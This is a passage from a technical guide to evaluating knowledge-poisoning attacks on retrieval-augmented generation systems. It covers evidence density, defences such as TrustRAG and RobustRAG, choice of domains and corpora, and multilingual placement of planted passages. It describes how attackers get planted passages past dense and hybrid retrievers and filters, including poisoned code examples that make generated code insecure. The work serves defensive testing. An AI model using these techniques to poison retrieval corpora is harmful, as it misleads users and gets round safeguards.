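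P(t) = C(5, t) × C(g, 5 − t) / C(5 + g, 5)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Genuine passages added | Average planted in top five | Chance of a planted majority | Chance of no planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 0.7 | 1.4% | 44% |

If the model always gave the answer supported by most of the retrieved passages, attacks would succeed on about 50% of queries in the medium version and 1.4% in the large one. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 3% in the large version, which is close to that rate, but on 11% in the medium version, far below 50%. In the medium version, the genuine passages probably either outrank the planted ones or are reinforced by what the model already knows.

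CorruptRAG-AK matches the 50% but reaches 20% where a vote predicts 1.4%. It seems to succeed often when planted passages are in the minority. That would make sense for text that gives the model a reason to discount the other passages as outdated, since adding more supposedly outdated passages would not make them more credible.

Attack success also fell substantially on the expansions of the four datasets other than Natural Questions. The exact rates depend on passage length, k, and the models available in early 2025.

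*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) reports a related effect without an attacker. The experiment used 200 questions that each had two valid answers. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had one, two or three. All the documents were factual and relevant. As the imbalance grew, the performance of two baseline systems fell by up to 8%, because they increasingly gave the better-supported answer and left out the other. Language models seem to respond to the number of documents on each side, at least when nothing else distinguishes the two sides.

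### What density does to a defence

On the original Natural Questions, no defence reliably protects against every attack. RobustRAG did better than InstructRAG against one false-answer attack but much worse against one refusal attack, so which of the two is better depends on the attacker's goal, even on a single dataset.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the defences on the other 14 datasets. Ranking defences by attack success is less informative on the large expansions, where few attacks may succeed even without a defence. If an undefended system gives PoisonedRAG's target answer on three queries out of 100, a defence can lower the rate by at most three percentage points. Two defences that differ widely on the original could score the same there, or swap ranks because of a single query. At high density, it is more useful to compare how many correct answers each defence loses.

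TrustRAG shows how large that loss can be. It looks for groups of very similar retrieved passages, because an attacker's passages for one query are often alike, and discards the suspicious ones. The language model then checks the remaining passages against its own knowledge. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, the attack failed even without a defence, and the system answered 99% of queries correctly. Adding TrustRAG reduced accuracy to 82%.

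The passage filter is the most likely cause. On the expanded datasets, TrustRAG wrongly removed most of the good passages. One model wrote all of the added text, and the passages for a given query share their opening words and their answer. They probably look more like an attack than ordinary evidence to a filter that searches for clusters of similar passages.

This makes the result harder to apply to other corpora. TrustRAG might do less damage in a corpus where a council page, a newspaper and a resident describe the same opening hours in different words. But it might do as much damage in a corpus full of press releases, product pages built from one template, or successive versions of a policy. An evaluator should test such a filter on the kind of repetition the real corpus contains.

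RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately, probably benefits from the same expansions, because they add five or 30 passages that can each answer the question alone. Suppose the town uses a RobustRAG-style defence with k = 5, and one retrieved passage is a planted closing notice. If the other four are genuine pages with the Sunday hours, four passages give "8 a.m." and one gives "closed". If only the timetable has the hours and the other three pages are about parking, one passage gives "8 a.m.", one gives "closed" and three give "I don't know", so no method of counting votes can identify the right answer.

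When all of the top five passages are planted, none of them supports the correct answer. A low attack success rate then means that the defence made the system refuse, answer from memory or make some other mistake, not that the defence recovered the answer from the corpus. Benchmarks therefore need to report accuracy under attack alongside the attack success rate.

### How far redundancy protects

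The idea that a corpus with many correct passages is safe has some support from work on corpora that nobody expanded. *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Weller, Khan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that large collections often state the same fact in several places. Its method rewrites the question in different ways to find passages that the attacker is less likely to have poisoned, then checks how often the predicted answer appears in them. This improved exact match, the share of answers that agree word for word with the reference, by nearly 20% across different amounts of poisoning.

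Their defence had to find redundant evidence that already existed, whereas RAG Security Bench supplies it in a form that is easy to retrieve. Real pages seldom open with the user's exact question. They may also give the answer in a table, mention it in passing or disagree about an exception such as school holidays. Thirty real web pages would probably give a system less protection than 30 passages written to answer the query, though measuring the difference would require a direct comparison.

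A specialist corpus may contain no redundant evidence. A hospital might have one current protocol for a drug, and a manufacturer one manual for a machine. An operator could add paraphrases of each document to outnumber an attacker's documents, but would have to update every paraphrase whenever the original changed. An outdated paraphrase could still give a withdrawn dose. For such a corpus, results at a density of one are more relevant than results at a density of 30.

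Attackers can also add copies. In the rough calculation above, five planted passages against 30 genuine ones take an average of 0.7 places in the top five. If the attacker also plants 30, the average returns to 2.5 and the chance of a planted majority to 50%. Generating the extra text takes little effort, as Pan, Chen and colleagues (2021) recognised in *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*. They found that even small amounts of false material caused large drops in accuracy, and that the threat grew when neural models produced fake documents at scale.

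However, more poison does not always help the attacker much. *RAG Safety* (2025) tested systems that retrieve from a knowledge graph, where each fact is a triple such as "Riverside pool, Sunday opening, 8 a.m." Attacks grew stronger with more planted triples per false answer, but levelled off after about four. By then, one system already failed to produce most of the exactly correct answers, so it had little accuracy left to lose. Further triples might also make the attack easier to detect. Attacks would probably level off later in a corpus with abundant genuine evidence, which is a reason to vary the amounts of genuine and planted text together.

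Counting passages has a more basic weakness, because some passages influence a model more than others. In one example from *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), a system based on GPT-4o correctly classified a true claim when it received a supporting document, but got the claim wrong when it retrieved several supporting documents and a misleading one. The dataset's broader results also show misleading documents outweighing supporting evidence.

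Dahal and Xiong found that attackers often need only one effective passage and rarely need several to work together. When they planted five passages per query on Natural Questions, the answers to 90 of 100 queries changed to include the attacker's target. Removing all the planted passages reversed 87 of those changes, but cutting the number in the context from five to one may achieve little.

Genuine evidence can form part of an attack. Dahal and Xiong tested planted passages that work only in combination with a genuine one. With the retriever Contriever and the language model Llama-3-8B, the system newly gave the target answer to 23 of 311 candidate questions from HotpotQA. A larger model produced no strict successes of this kind, though it remained vulnerable to PoisonedRAG. Extra copies of the genuine passage would not counteract such an attack and might make the genuine passage it depends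 on easier to retrieve.

### Copies and independent sources

Six forum posts that quote the council timetable add six passages but no new source, so if the timetable is wrong, all seven pages are wrong. The repeated passages could still protect the system against a false closing notice, because a language model may treat each repetition as further support, but an attacker can exploit the same tendency by repeating a false claim.

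*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) offers a way to measure the difference between repeating evidence and adding new evidence. It uses 101 debatable claims with crowd-annotated evidence on each side. The basic prompt contains two records on one side and one on the other. A second version adds three copies of the single record. A third replaces those copies with three different pieces of evidence for the same side, keeping the number of records and the amount of visible text the same as in the second.

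Comparing the second and third versions shows how much independent evidence adds beyond repetition. A fourth version keeps the copies but labels which records belong together and tells the model to count each source once. Every claim goes through all four versions, with both assignments of sides and both orders, which makes 16 trials per claim.

A poisoning test can use the same approach. The evaluator might run a query with one timetable and one planted notice, then add three copies of the timetable, then replace those copies with three independent confirmations of similar length. If the copies protect the system as well as the independent sources do, the model is responding to repetition, and an attacker can probably gain just as much by repeating the planted notice.

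### Finding the evidence that is already there

Incomplete relevance labels are a poor measure of how much correct evidence a corpus contains. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports how often these labels miss supporting evidence in long documents with text and images. In one dataset, each question came with 15 candidate pieces of evidence. For 102 of 196 questions, at least two candidates supported the same fact. For 47 of those 102 questions, one of these candidates had the official label and another did not.

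The unlabelled copies also often reach the model. On another dataset, the researchers looked at 48 questions whose supporting fact also appeared on a second, unlabelled page. For about half, the top five results contained both pages. Counting only labelled pages would have recorded one piece of evidence when the model received two.

Shrinking a corpus can also unintentionally change its density of correct evidence. The main experiment in *ToxicRAG* indexes only the clean passages associated with 100 sampled questions. For Natural Questions, that leaves between 115 and 127 of 2,681,468 passages, or slightly more than one per question. This reduces the compute needed but removes any unlabelled passage that also supports an answer. With k = 5, passages about unrelated questions will fill most of the retrieval slots not taken by the attacker's passages. The attack would probably be less effective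 on the full corpus.

*ToxicRAG* includes a separate experiment that adds sampled background documents while keeping the labelled evidence fixed. This is a better way to study the effect of corpus size, provided the evaluator checks whether any background documents contain the answer.

### Measuring density and reporting by level

An evaluator can measure and vary evidence density as follows.

1. For each target query, write down the correct answer and the facts a passage must contain to support it. If the answer needs two facts from different documents, count the support for each separately, since ten copies of one cannot replace the other.
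2. Search the clean corpus with at least one sparse and one dense retriever, using several wordings of the question. Search for the answer itself too. Combine the results, going well beyond the k passages that the system normally uses.
3. Have a person, or a language model whose decisions a person checks on a sample, mark each passage as supporting the answer, contradicting it or doing neither. Group passages that derive from the same source. Record both the number of supporting passages and the number of independent sources, and treat both as minimum figures because the search may have missed some.
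4. Count how many supporting passages reach the model in the clean run. A query with 20 in the corpus and none in the top k has the same evidence in its prompt as a query with none at all.
5. Sort the queries into levels, such as one supporting passage, two to four, and five or more. Keep queries with no support separate, since the correct response to them is usually to decline.
6. Take queries that naturally have many supporting passages and run them again after removing all but four, and then all but one. Replace the removed text with irrelevant passages of similar length so that the corpus stays the same size. This changes the density without changing the questions and requires no synthetic evidence.
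7. Run each level with a fixed number of planted passages. Then run it again with a number that rises in proportion to the genuine evidence, to represent an attacker who responds to a crowded corpus.

At every level of correct evidence, the report should give the attack success rate, the accuracy on clean and poisoned corpora, and the number of genuine supporting passages left in the prompt with the defence on and off. Sung and colleagues similarly measure retained evidence as well as exposure to poison, because a filter can reduce both.

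Reporting results for each level of correct evidence also lets readers estimate how a defence would perform on a different corpus. In this invented example, a filter harms performance mostly on queries with only one supporting passage.

| Supporting passages | Attack success, filter off | Attack success, filter on | Clean accuracy, filter off | Clean accuracy, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 35% | 90% | 70% |
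| 2 to 4 | 40% | 15% | 95% | 88% |
| 5 or more | 10% | 5% | 98% | 96% |

If w(d) is the share of queries at level d and s(d) is the score at that level, the expected overall score is

Σ w(d) × s(d)

Suppose 10% of the queries in a public benchmark have one supporting passage, 30% have two to four and 60% have five or more. The filter then lowers attack success from 26% to 11%, and clean accuracy from about 96% to 91%. For queries to the town's help page, the shares might be 70%, 20% and 10%, because most facts appear only on the council's own site. The same filter then lowers attack success from 65% to 28%, but clean accuracy falls from about 92% to 76%.

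This estimate assumes that queries at the same level behave alike in both corpora. They may not, because benchmark questions with one supporting passage could concern obscure facts, while such questions on the town's site could be the ones residents ask most. The runs in step 6 help to check this. If removing evidence from the same queries changes the results much less than the table suggests, the differences between the table's levels come more from the questions than from evidence density, and the town should measure the filter on its own queries.

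## Choosing domains

Sung and colleagues planted five passages per query, each containing two words picked at random from the query. With a hybrid retriever, at least one planted passage reached the top ten for 85% of queries in the medical set NFCorpus and 51% in the scientific set SciFact. This gap may have more to do with query length than with medical search being easier to poison, because two words make up about 80% of the usable words in an average NFCorpus query and only 28% in a SciFact one.

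The word "domain" covers at least six properties that matter in a poisoning test: vocabulary, document length, query type, corpus size, who may add documents, and the harm of a wrong answer. Dataset names don't reliably indicate these properties. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) uses questions from HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but searches the same copy of English Wikipedia for all three. The Natural Questions corpus in *SilentRetrieval* (2026) has 361,000 passages, compared with about 2.68 million in BEIR's version, so five planted passages make up a share of the corpus more than seven times as large.

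### The six properties

A domain's vocabulary affects how much planted text stands out. A passage about getting past a login screen is ordinary on a computer-security forum but odd on a town website. A filter that flags rare words could therefore catch it on the website but miss it on the forum.

Length can also reveal which passages are poisoned. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested defences on Wikipedia, medical, financial and legal corpora. On Natural Questions, the poisoned passages were as long as genuine ones, but in the medical corpus their lengths did not overlap. TrustRAG's filter for similar passages caught all the poisoned medical passages, but it missed 83% after Kumar and Sahaym padded them to normal length with words in random order. The padding may also have made the passages less alike, so length may not be the only cause. Testers can avoid the problem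 by matching the lengths of poisoned and genuine passages before they run any defence.

Queries differ in length and in what the user assumes. They average 6 words in MS MARCO, 9 in Natural Questions, 11 in the investment set FiQA and 193 in ArguAna, where each query is a whole argument. Sung and colleagues looked separately at 162 SciFact queries with at least eight usable words. Passages containing two of those words reached the top ten for 40% of the queries, and passages containing four did so for 90%. One user may ask whether a herb treats asthma, while another assumes it does and asks why. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) examines how such assumptions in health questions interact with the type of document retrieved.

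Because corpora differ in size, benchmark designers must choose between planting a fixed number of passages and planting a fixed share. Fifty passages make up 0.6% of ArguAna but 0.001% of HotpotQA. A fixed number models an attacker with limited time, while a fixed share models one who can post automatically. Either is reasonable if the report gives both the number and the share.

The last two properties are not in the text. *VerTox* (2026), an attack on ranking models, limits its claims to open settings such as web search and excludes corpora behind firewalls. Many organisations have corpora that are only partly open. The town's help page, for example, draws on a forum where anyone can post and a timetable that only council staff can edit. A realistic test would let the attacker add forum posts but not timetables, and would give the defence each document's source.

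Defences need to be better in domains where wrong answers do more harm. A town may accept that attackers can change 5% of answers about its swimming pools, but a hospital could not accept the same rate for drug doses. Refusing to answer can also do harm, though less when a nurse can phone a pharmacist than when no one else is available.

### Fifty passages in eight other corpora

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues tested whether an attack made for one domain works in others. They assumed an attacker with full access to the retriever (Contriever) and a large set of typical queries. Using Natural Questions, they produced 50 passages of unnatural text, each intended to rank highly for a broad group of queries, and planted them in eight other BEIR corpora. An attack succeeded if any of the 50 reached the top 20 results.

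| Corpus | Documents | Planted share | Top-20 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 0.001% | 100.0% |
| FEVER | 5.4 million | 0.001% | 97.9% |
| Quora | 522,000 | 0.01% | 97.2% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 0.0006% | 95.3% |
| FiQA | 57,600 | 0.09% | 94.1% |
| TREC-COVID | 171,000 | 0.03% | 90.0% |
| SCIDOCS | 25,000 | 0.2% | 76.1% |
| ArguAna | 8,700 | 0.6% | 69.6% |

The attack was least effective in the two smallest corpora, where the planted passages made up the largest share of the text. Corpus size therefore can't explain the pattern. Query type might explain it, at least for ArguAna, whose queries are long arguments that are very different from the short questions the attack was based on.

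These figures measure retrieval only, and the attack depended heavily on the retriever. When Zhong and colleagues tested passages made for one retriever on a similar one, fewer than 0.5% of queries returned any of them. The attack did not transfer at all between different families of retriever, as with BM25.

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) confirmed most of the original paper's results within a single dataset. With 50 planted passages, Contriever failed on 99.2% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 99.4% in the original. A version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO was much more vulnerable than first reported, with one planted passage reaching its top 20 for 48% of the queries. The original paper gave 0.5%, possibly because of a typing error.

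They also tested an attacker who knows the corpus but has no queries. Planted passages making up 0.01% of the corpus, or about one passage in ArguAna and six in FiQA, reached the top 20 for over 80% of queries with either version of Contriever. The same attack had little effect on DRAGON+ or on two versions of DPR, another dense retriever.

The likely reason is that an inner product increases with a passage vector's length as well as its alignment with the query. In the ArguAna test, the planted passages had an average vector length of 8.5 in Contriever, compared with 1.7 for genuine passages. In DRAGON+, the averages were 71 and 66. A passage with an oversized vector can score well for almost any query, whatever its subject. The 2023 results across domains may therefore reflect a property of Contriever more than anything the domains have in common.

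This attack works much less well on newer retrievers. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) made 50 passages for each combination of retriever and dataset, again with full access to the retriever. The table shows top-20 success rates. All but the first two retrievers in it are adapted from large language models.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
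|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When Li and colleagues moved passages from one retriever to another, success stayed below 1% for every pair and dataset.

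Linq's rate is three times as high on HotpotQA as on Natural Questions. Both sets use Wikipedia, so subject matter is unlikely to be the cause. HotpotQA's questions are about twice as long and need facts from more than one document, so a test that varied only the subject would miss this difference.

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 paper repeated the test of transfer across domains on newer retrievers, so the 94.1% on FiQA should not be quoted as a current risk. A retriever that resists unnatural text may also still be vulnerable to readable text. In a smaller check outside their main comparison, Sung and colleagues tested BGE-small, a pretrained dense retriever, with planted passages that contained the whole query. At least one planted passage reached the top ten for every query in SciFact and NFCorpus.

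### A security forum and an encyclopaedia

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, March 2026) treats the corpus as its main variable. It compares Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security, with the Wikipedia articles in FEVER.

The attack plants two documents, one that looks harmless and one that contains harmful instructions. Thornton counts co-retrieval when both documents reach the top k for the target query. An attack is stealthy if fewer than 30% of harmless queries retrieve the planted documents. It succeeds overall only if it achieves both co-retrieval and stealth.

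| Corpus and attack | Retriever | Documents | Attacks | Co-retrieval | Stealth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security forum, pilot | Dense | 67,941 | 9 | 44% | 67% | 11% |
| FEVER, pilot | Dense | 96,561 | 9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| FEVER, larger test | Dense and hybrid | 2,000 | 25 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Security forum, aimed at vectors | Dense | 67,941 | 50 | 38% | 48% or 62% | 6% |
| Security forum, aimed at vectors | Hybrid | 67,941 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
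| Security forum, aimed at vectors and words | Hybrid | 2,000 | 25 | 100% | 20–44% | 20–44% |

Thornton gives two figures for stealth in the fourth row, without explaining the difference.

The contrast between the first two rows makes sense because few encyclopaedia articles discuss how to get around a login system, so the planted documents easily rank at the top for the target query. They also turn up for harmless queries that mention something related to security. In the forum, they compete with thousands of genuine posts on the same subject.

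Thornton concludes that FEVER's general vocabulary protects it, but the subject of the attack stayed the same when the corpus changed. Someone attacking an encyclopaedia would probably choose a subject that it covers well. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports that none of 100 planted documents aimed at Natural Questions queries reached the top five for any of 100 unrelated queries, so the true rate is probably below 4%.

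The stealth score depends largely on which harmless queries are chosen. A false notice planted about the Riverside pool may well appear for a question about the Riverside library, but not for one about parking permits. Testers should include both kinds of query and report the results for each separately.

The 25 attacks in the larger FEVER test are weaker evidence than 25 independent attacks would be, because they repeat five scenarios five times each. Thornton also cut the corpus to 2,000 articles, about 2% of the original, to save computing time. With fewer genuine articles to compete against, planted documents reach the top more easily for both target and harmless queries. The average retrieval rate on harmless queries was between 50% and 70% in the pilot and between 92% and 100% in the sample.

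#### What hybrid retrieval did and did not stop

The most practical result is that hybrid retrieval reduced co-retrieval on the security forum from 38% to 0%. The planted text scored well on vector similarity but lacked the query's exact words, so BM25 lowered its rank. The result held whether the vector score had 30%, 50% or 70% of the weight. The test used only 50 attacks, so the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

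Thornton then tried an attack aimed at both kinds of score and reports an overall success rate of 20% to 44%. This range is not comparable with the earlier 38%, which is a co-retrieval rate. Co-retrieval went from 38% to 0% and then to 100%, while overall success went from 6% to 0% and then to 20–44%. The attack designed for hybrid retrieval did better on both measures than the original attack did against a dense retriever, though the smaller corpus may explain part of that.

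Thornton recommends giving vectors no more than half the weight. That setting let through 36% to 44% of the attack aimed at both scores, compared with 20% when vectors had 70% of the weight. The best weight depends on which attacker the operator expects, and Thornton did not measure how the weight affects ordinary search quality. Hybrid retrieval also failed completely in Sung and colleagues' SciFact test, where the planted passages echoed the query.

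In a small test on 156,777 documents from a network-security vendor, attacks made for other corpora failed in all three scenarios, while attacks made for the vendor's own system succeeded in all three. Thornton takes this as evidence that poisoning depends on the corpus. However, the vendor's system also used a different embedding model, and work by Zhong and by Li suggests that this difference alone could have made the attacks designed for other corpora fail.

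The corpus effect is best treated as a promising hypothesis, because a single researcher ran all these experiments on few scenarios. It still gives testers a good reason to include a corpus where the attack's vocabulary is normal. A detector that looked for unusual keywords scored 0.40 out of 1 on FEVER and 0.01 on the security forum.

### Misleading evidence that nobody planted

A corpus can mislead a model even when no attacker has tampered with it. *Worse than Zero-shot?* introduced RAGuard, a set of 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checker PolitiFact had judged true or false. Its corpus contains 16,331 Reddit documents, found by searching for keywords from each claim. Two unrelated defences are also called RAGuard.

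GPT-4 labelled the documents by trying to judge each claim from one document alone. A document counted as supporting if the verdict was right and misleading if it was wrong. About 16% were supporting, 11% misleading and 73% unrelated.

All eight language models tested judged the claims less accurately with five retrieved documents than with none. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points for DeepSeek R1 (from 70% to 58%), six for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and less than one for o4-mini. With only misleading documents, the models' accuracy was between 27% and 46%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

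Misleading posts are only part of the explanation. Only 36% of the claims have any supporting document, so retrieval often returned nothing useful. PolitiFact's verdicts may also have been in the models' training data. The results on misleading documents are partly circular, since documents were labeled misleading because they had misled a model. Claude and Gemini mostly agreed with GPT-4's labels on a sample, which suggests that the documents mislead models in general, but they may not mislead people. In a study of 64 cases, two people with little political knowledge did better with the documents than without them, and two experts did about equally well either way.

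RAGuard has no attacker and no planted text, so it can't produce an attack success rate by itself. It is more useful as a difficult clean corpus, because Reddit posts are opinionated, sarcastic and often wrong. A tester could first run the defence on the unmodified corpus, count the supporting posts the defence removes, and only then add poisoned passages.

### Medicine, law, finance and code

#### Medicine

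Medicine has the most specialised poisoning tests. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) describes a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in which poisoned evidence, or a poisoned chain of reasoning, supports a particular wrong option. Each poisoned item has a clean counterpart, so testers can count how many answers outside knowledge corrects and how many it spoils. Independent reviewers checked the medical content. Multiple choice makes scoring easy, but patients' questions don't come with four answer options, and the format can't detect dangerous omissions.

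*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends poisoning attacks to medical systems that retrieve images as well as text. It assumes the attacker doesn't know the user's query in advance, which is realistic for a hospital, where outsiders rarely see what doctors type.

#### Law and finance

Legal tests seem to be rare. Kumar and Sahaym include a legal corpus, but its clean passages are all almost the same length, so planted text of any other length is easy to spot. A better legal test would keep natural variation in length and include repealed rules alongside current ones. An attack that presents the correct answer as out of date works well on Natural Questions, and it may be more believable in law, where correct answers do go out of date.

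Studies usually represent finance with FiQA, whose documents are posts about investing, many of them informal. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested their defences on it alongside Natural Questions, and both Zhong and Li used it for attacks. A good result on FiQA is therefore more relevant to a bank's customer forum than to a system that reads annual reports, where the evidence may be a single figure in a table.

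#### Code

Programming assistants often retrieve code examples, and an attacker may want an assistant to copy a security flaw from one. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that a single poisoned example made about 48% of the code written by the model CodeLlama vulnerable. The poisoning had a negligible effect on how well the code performed its task, so a test that checked only whether programs work would have missed the attack.

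Models also write insecure code without an attack, so the comparison needs a control. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) adds 85 vulnerable Java and C functions to a corpus of 12,053 entries. For the control, it adds safe versions of the same functions instead. The two corpora are the same size and have almost the same content, so any difference in the output should come from the flaws. Other domains could copy this design by adding a true notice in one run and a false notice of the same length, on the same subject, in another.

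*Across Programming Language Silos* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 programming languages with nearly 14,000 tasks. It corrupts existing examples instead of planting new ones, so it tests damage to a corpus more than poisoning in the strict sense. The damage was greatest when the example and the task used the same language. However, the corpus contains a correct solution to every task, and clean examples in the same language raised the average share of tasks solved by three multilingual models from 58% to 94%. Corruption probably matters less in practice, where the exact solution is seldom available to copy.

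### Choosing a set of corpora

With enough datasets, statistical analysis can separate the effects of some of these properties. For ordinary retrieval, Li et al. (2026) grouped 30 datasets by task, query type and source, and used a model that accounts for differences between individual datasets. A poisoning test with four or five corpora is too small for this kind of analysis.

A tester can instead change one property at a time within a corpus. They can split the same documents into short and long passages, write each question both as keywords and as a full sentence, or remove background documents while keeping the evidence. They can also vary the attacker's access by allowing writes to one source and then to all of them. If the attack success rate hardly changes when passage length doubles, length probably doesn't explain why the rate differs between two corpora.

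A small team could begin with Natural Questions, which allows comparison with earlier work, and add the corpus closest to its own documents. A third corpus should differ from both in several properties, especially any that the defence seems to rely on. For a filter that flags odd vocabulary, the security forum would be a harder test than another set of Wikipedia questions.

| Domain | Property it adds | Usable corpus | Main limit |
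|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | A large, tidy corpus and short questions | Natural Questions, 2.68 million passages | Models may know the answers already |
| Science | Longer queries and technical claims | SciFact, 5,183 documents | Small corpus |
| Medicine | Very short queries and serious harm | NFCorpus, 3,633 documents | No reference answers |
| Finance | Informal posts from many contributors | FiQA, 57,638 documents | Few formal documents |
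| Computer security | Attack vocabulary that is normal in the corpus | Security Stack Exchange, 67,941 documents | Testers must supply queries and labels |
| Politics | Genuine posts that disagree or mislead | RAGuard, 16,331 documents | GPT-4 assigned the document labels |
| Debate | Queries as long as documents | ArguAna, 8,674 documents | No single correct answer |
| Code | Harm that can go unnoticed in working output | The 12,053-entry pool in *CodePoisonRAG* | Needs security checks as well as tests of function |
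| Law | Rules that change over time | The operator's own documents, including repealed rules | Experts must write and check the answers |
| Internal procedures | Restricted access and facts the model has not learned | The operator's own documents | Other teams may be unable to repeat the test |

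## Choosing languages and where the poisoned text appears

Suppose many of the town's residents speak Spanish at home. The help page accepts questions in Spanish, but the council publishes almost everything in English, and people post on the forum in Spanish, English and Polish. An attacker who wants Spanish speakers to believe that the pool is closed on Sundays can write the false notice in any of the three languages. An English-only test can't show which language would work best for the attacker, or whether a filter tuned on English text would catch the notice in Spanish or Polish.

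### The language settings

The query, the genuine evidence and the poisoned passage can each be in a different language, and some pipelines also use a translator. The table lists the main combinations and the component that each one tests most.

| Setting | Query | Genuine evidence | Poison | What could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One non-English language | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish | The retriever, model or defence may handle Spanish less well than English |
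| Cross-lingual retrieval | Spanish | English | English | The retriever may miss the English pages that contradict the poison |
| Mixed corpus, poison in the query's language | Spanish | English and Spanish | Spanish | The retriever or reranker may favour the poison for its language |
| Mixed corpus, poison in English | Spanish | English and Spanish | English | The model may give English text more weight |
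| Mixed corpus, poison in a third language | Spanish | English and Spanish | Polish | The defence may not cover Polish, although the retriever and model do |
| Query translation | Spanish, translated into English | English | English | The translator may change a name or the meaning before the search |
| Document translation | Spanish | English and Spanish, translated into English after retrieval | Any | The translator may smooth out odd wording that a later filter looks for |

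The first setting repeats an ordinary poisoning test in another language, so it is the easiest to run and to compare with earlier work. It cannot show what happens when text crosses from one language to another.

A variant of the second setting, in which every genuine page is in English and the attacker posts in Spanish, is worth running separately. A sparse retriever such as BM25 matches words, and the Spanish query may share only "Riverside" with the council timetable but shares most of its words with the false notice. The notice then ranks first because it is the only Spanish text about the pool.

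*Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) is a good model for building such data, although it doesn't include an attacker. It translates the queries, answers, passages, prompts and worked examples of existing question sets, so an experimenter can set the language of each part separately. A poisoning test needs the same control, including over the prompt. If the instructions switch to Spanish whenever the query does, either switch could explain a change in the results.

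### One question in a mixed corpus

A resident asks, "¿A qué hora abre la piscina Riverside los domingos?" The corpus holds three passages with the correct time, 8 a.m., and the attacker adds one notice saying the pool is closed on Sundays. The evaluator runs the query three times, with the notice in a different language each time.

In this invented example, k = 3 and the retriever adds a bonus of 0.08 to the scores of passages in the query's language and 0.04 to those of passages in English. Real retrievers have no separate bonus. Their language bias comes from training, and an evaluator sees only the final score.

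| Passage | Language | Match in meaning | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council timetable, 8 a.m. | English | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Forum post, 8 a.m. | Spanish | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| News story, 8 a.m. | English | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Page about pool prices | Spanish | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| False notice, first run | Spanish | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| False notice, second run | English | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
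| False notice, third run | Polish | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

The Spanish notice ranks first. The English one ranks third and pushes out the news story. The Polish one ranks fifth and never reaches the model, so its failure doesn't show how the model handles Polish evidence.

If the system answers "closed" in the first run and "8 a.m." in the second, the model may have relied on the notice more because it was in Spanish, or because it came first in the prompt. A fixed-context run can distinguish between these explanations. The evaluator skips retrieval, gives the model the same passages in the same order, and changes only the language of the false notice.

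Over many queries, it helps to split the answer attack success rate into two parts. Let R be the retrieval attack success rate, and G the share of those retrieved cases in which the model gives the target answer. If the system never gives the target answer without a poisoned passage, then:

Answer attack success rate = R × G

| Language of the poison | R | G | Answer attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
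| Spanish | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| English | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Polish | 20% | 50% | 10% |

In these invented figures, the model is slightly more likely to base its answer on the English notice, but the retriever's tendency to favor Spanish text has a larger effect. Separating the two effects also shows a risk in replacing the town's retriever with one that treats all languages equally. Spanish poison would probably reach fewer prompts, but Polish poison would reach more.

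Benchmark designers should also count supporting passages separately for each language. In the example, only one Spanish passage gives the right hours. Deleting it would remove just a third of the correct evidence overall, but would leave a Spanish notice as the only Spanish text about Sundays.

### Disputed territories in 49 languages

Retrievers do show preferences of this kind on real documents. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced BordIRLines, a set of 720 multiple-choice queries about which country 251 disputed territories belong to. The queries cover 49 languages, and the system searches 61,834 Wikipedia passages.

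An OpenAI embedding model was 1.29 times as likely to retrieve a passage in the query's language as one in another language. For M3, an open multilingual retriever, the ratio was 1.64. OpenAI's model also returned about 1.7 times as many English passages as M3 did. An attacker's best choice of language may therefore depend on the retriever, and results with one retriever don't reliably predict results with another.

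The benchmark compares several ways of choosing documents by language. The system can search only the query's language, only English, the query's language plus English, or all the languages relevant to the dispute. In a fifth mode, it receives documents only in a language other than the query's.

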